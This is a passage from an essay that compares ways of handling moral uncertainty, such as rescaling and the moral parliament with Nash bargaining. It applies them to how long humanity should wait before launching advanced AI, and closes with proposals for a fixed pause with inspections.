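This method's results depend on how we divide theories up. Newberry and Ord describe someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, split equally between ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. Egoism is then the most probable theory, so under this method the person should act selfishly despite being 90% sure that this is wrong. Similarly, if our 90% credence were split equally between ten slightly different person-affecting theories, each would have 9%. The total view would then come first at 10%, and the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to 38.

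A related method is to choose the option most likely to be permissible, so that ten theories with the same recommendation count together. This works for yes-or-no questions but badly for dates, because ten theories that disagreed by a few months would each recommend a different day, and the total view's date would again have the most support.

### Putting the theories on an equal footing

We could instead keep expected moral value but rescale the theories so that none has more influence just because its numbers are larger. One way is to give each theory's best option a score of 1 and its worst option a score of 0. If the only options are 9.4 and 38 years, the earlier launch has an expected score of 0.9 and the later one 0.1, so we should choose the earlier launch, which the more probable theory favors. If we can choose any date between them, the best wait is about 11 years. Giving the total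 view a 10% probability then adds a year and a half to the wait instead of almost 29 years.

The answer depends on which options we include. If we add never launching, which is the worst option on both theories, the best wait falls from 11 years to 10. It seems wrong that adding such an option should change the date. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest rescaling only over options that no alternative beats on every theory. In our example these are waits of 9.4 to 38 years, so the best wait is 11 years again.

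Rescaling also discards information that seems relevant. With it, the best wait would be 11 years whether survival led to 10¹⁴ future lives or 10¹⁶. Someone who thinks the total view might be true presumably thinks this difference might matter a great deal.

### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed that we imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. His example also had a 90/10 split, but between egoism and total utilitarianism. He thought someone with that split might give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live completely selfishly.

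In an ordinary vote, 90 delegates out of 100 could ignore the other ten. Bostrom and Toby Ord, who developed the idea together, prevent this by having the delegates believe that a lottery will settle the matter, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Each group therefore has a reason to bargain with even a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never has to act on an unlucky draw.

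In our example, the 90 delegates for existing people believe that without a deal there is a 10% chance of a 38-year wait. This lottery gives existing people a life expectancy of about 875 years, so these delegates should accept any compromise that gives them more. The lottery also gives an 82% chance of survival, so the ten delegates for the total view should accept any compromise that raises that chance. Every wait between about 10 and 15 years satisfies both groups.

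To choose a date within this range, we can use the formula that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. We choose the option that maximises

(L − L₀)^0.9 × (S − S₀)^0.1

Here L is the life expectancy of existing people and S is humanity's chance of survival. L₀ and S₀ are their values if the delegates fail to agree, and the exponents are the credences. If the delegates would otherwise use the lottery, the formula gives a wait of 11 years. Existing people lose about four years of life expectancy compared with the date that is best for them, while humanity's chance of survival rises from 81% to 83%.

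But the negotiators are imaginary, so nobody knows what would happen if they failed to agree. If each side would get only what the other side's favourite date gives it, the formula gives 13 years. If failure meant launching immediately, it gives just under 10. This difference is small compared with the gap between 9.4 and 38 years, so the parliament is more useful than this uncertainty suggests.

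### What a parliament can trade

Delegates can also trade votes on different issues. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who thinks total utilitarianism and common-sense morality are equally likely to be right. She has to decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to spend $1 million on homeless people or on reducing extinction risk. If she takes the decisions separately, she should flip a coin for each under the formula. If she takes them together, the delegates can make an obvious deal, because the utilitarian delegates care most about the money and the common-sense delegates care most about the killing. She should then spend the money on reducing extinction risk and not kill the one person, even though the other two will die.

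The launch date offers less room for this kind of trade, since existing people have centuries of life at stake and their delegates would also consider it their most important issue. Trading on spending may be easier. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, from the Happier Lives Institute, considers the proposal that someone with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health should give 60% of their donations to global health. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) examines a version of bargaining in which each theory's representatives receive a share of a person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. We can't divide a launch date between two theories, but we could choose the date that is best for existing people and spend a tenth of the budget on making the launch safer.

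Jenny's result depends on how she groups her decisions, which is a serious flaw if no grouping is correct. Newberry and Ord admit that putting every decision of a lifetime into one negotiation would solve this but would be hopelessly complicated. Voting can also produce cycles. With three equally probable theories, a majority might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that their formula rates splitting a donation and using a suitably weighted coin to decide who gets all of it as equally good, though few people who want to split their donations would be happy with the coin. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected moral value.

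Still, bargaining limits fanaticism better than expected moral value does, because a view gets more delegates only when it has higher credence. For the same reason, advocates of the total view may find bargaining unacceptable. The 11-year bargain makes survival 12 percentage points less likely than a 38-year wait would. That is an expected loss of more than 10¹⁵ future lives, accepted to spare existing people a loss about 43,000 times smaller.

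### A bargain over the launch

In an online discussion of his 2026 paper, Bostrom wrote that the person-affecting stance might be one component of a more plausible complex view, or a caucus in a moral parliament. On this reading, the paper's launch dates reflect only one of several moral views, and nobody should adopt them as policy before considering the others. He hasn't said how much weight he would give the person-affecting stance, so it is hard to tell what he would recommend overall.

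His idea of a short pause once a system is ready may be the best basis for an agreement. In the scenario described earlier, launch risk falls quickly for the first 1.3 years of the pause and much more slowly after that. Suppose such a system is ready today with a launch risk of 50%, and the other numbers in our example stay the same.

| Pause | Launch risk | Life expectancy of existing people | Chance that humanity survives |
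|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| 1.3 years | 25% | 1,015 years | 75% |
| 6.3 years | 19% | 970 years | 80% |
| 76 years | 5% | 230 years | 88% |

Both sides' delegates prefer to wait for the first 1.3 years, which achieves about two-thirds of the possible improvement in humanity's chance of survival. After that, the delegates for existing people want to launch, while those for the total view want to wait another 75 years. The bargaining formula gives a pause of a little over three years if the alternative to agreement is a lottery, and 6.3 years if each side would otherwise get the other's preferred pause. With the 6.3-year pause, existing people give up about 45 years of life expectancy, and the total view's delegates give up eight percentage points of survival probability.

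The delegates would also have to settle how quickly to build the system. Bostrom advises hurrying, which would be a concession by the total view's delegates. If the system would normally take ten years to build, and launch risk would fall by 5% a year during that time, launching after the 1.3-year pause would carry a 15% risk. If developers could build it immediately, launching after the same pause would carry a 25% risk. Hurrying would add about 110 years to existing people's life expectancy but lower humanity's chance of survival from 84% to 75%. The total view's delegates could reasonably ask for a longer pause or much more safety research in return.

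Neither side wants a pause that never ends. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest AI centres were idle. The end date would protect existing people from an endless delay. Delegates for the total view would probably want a right to extend the pause if safety was still improving quickly when it was due to end.
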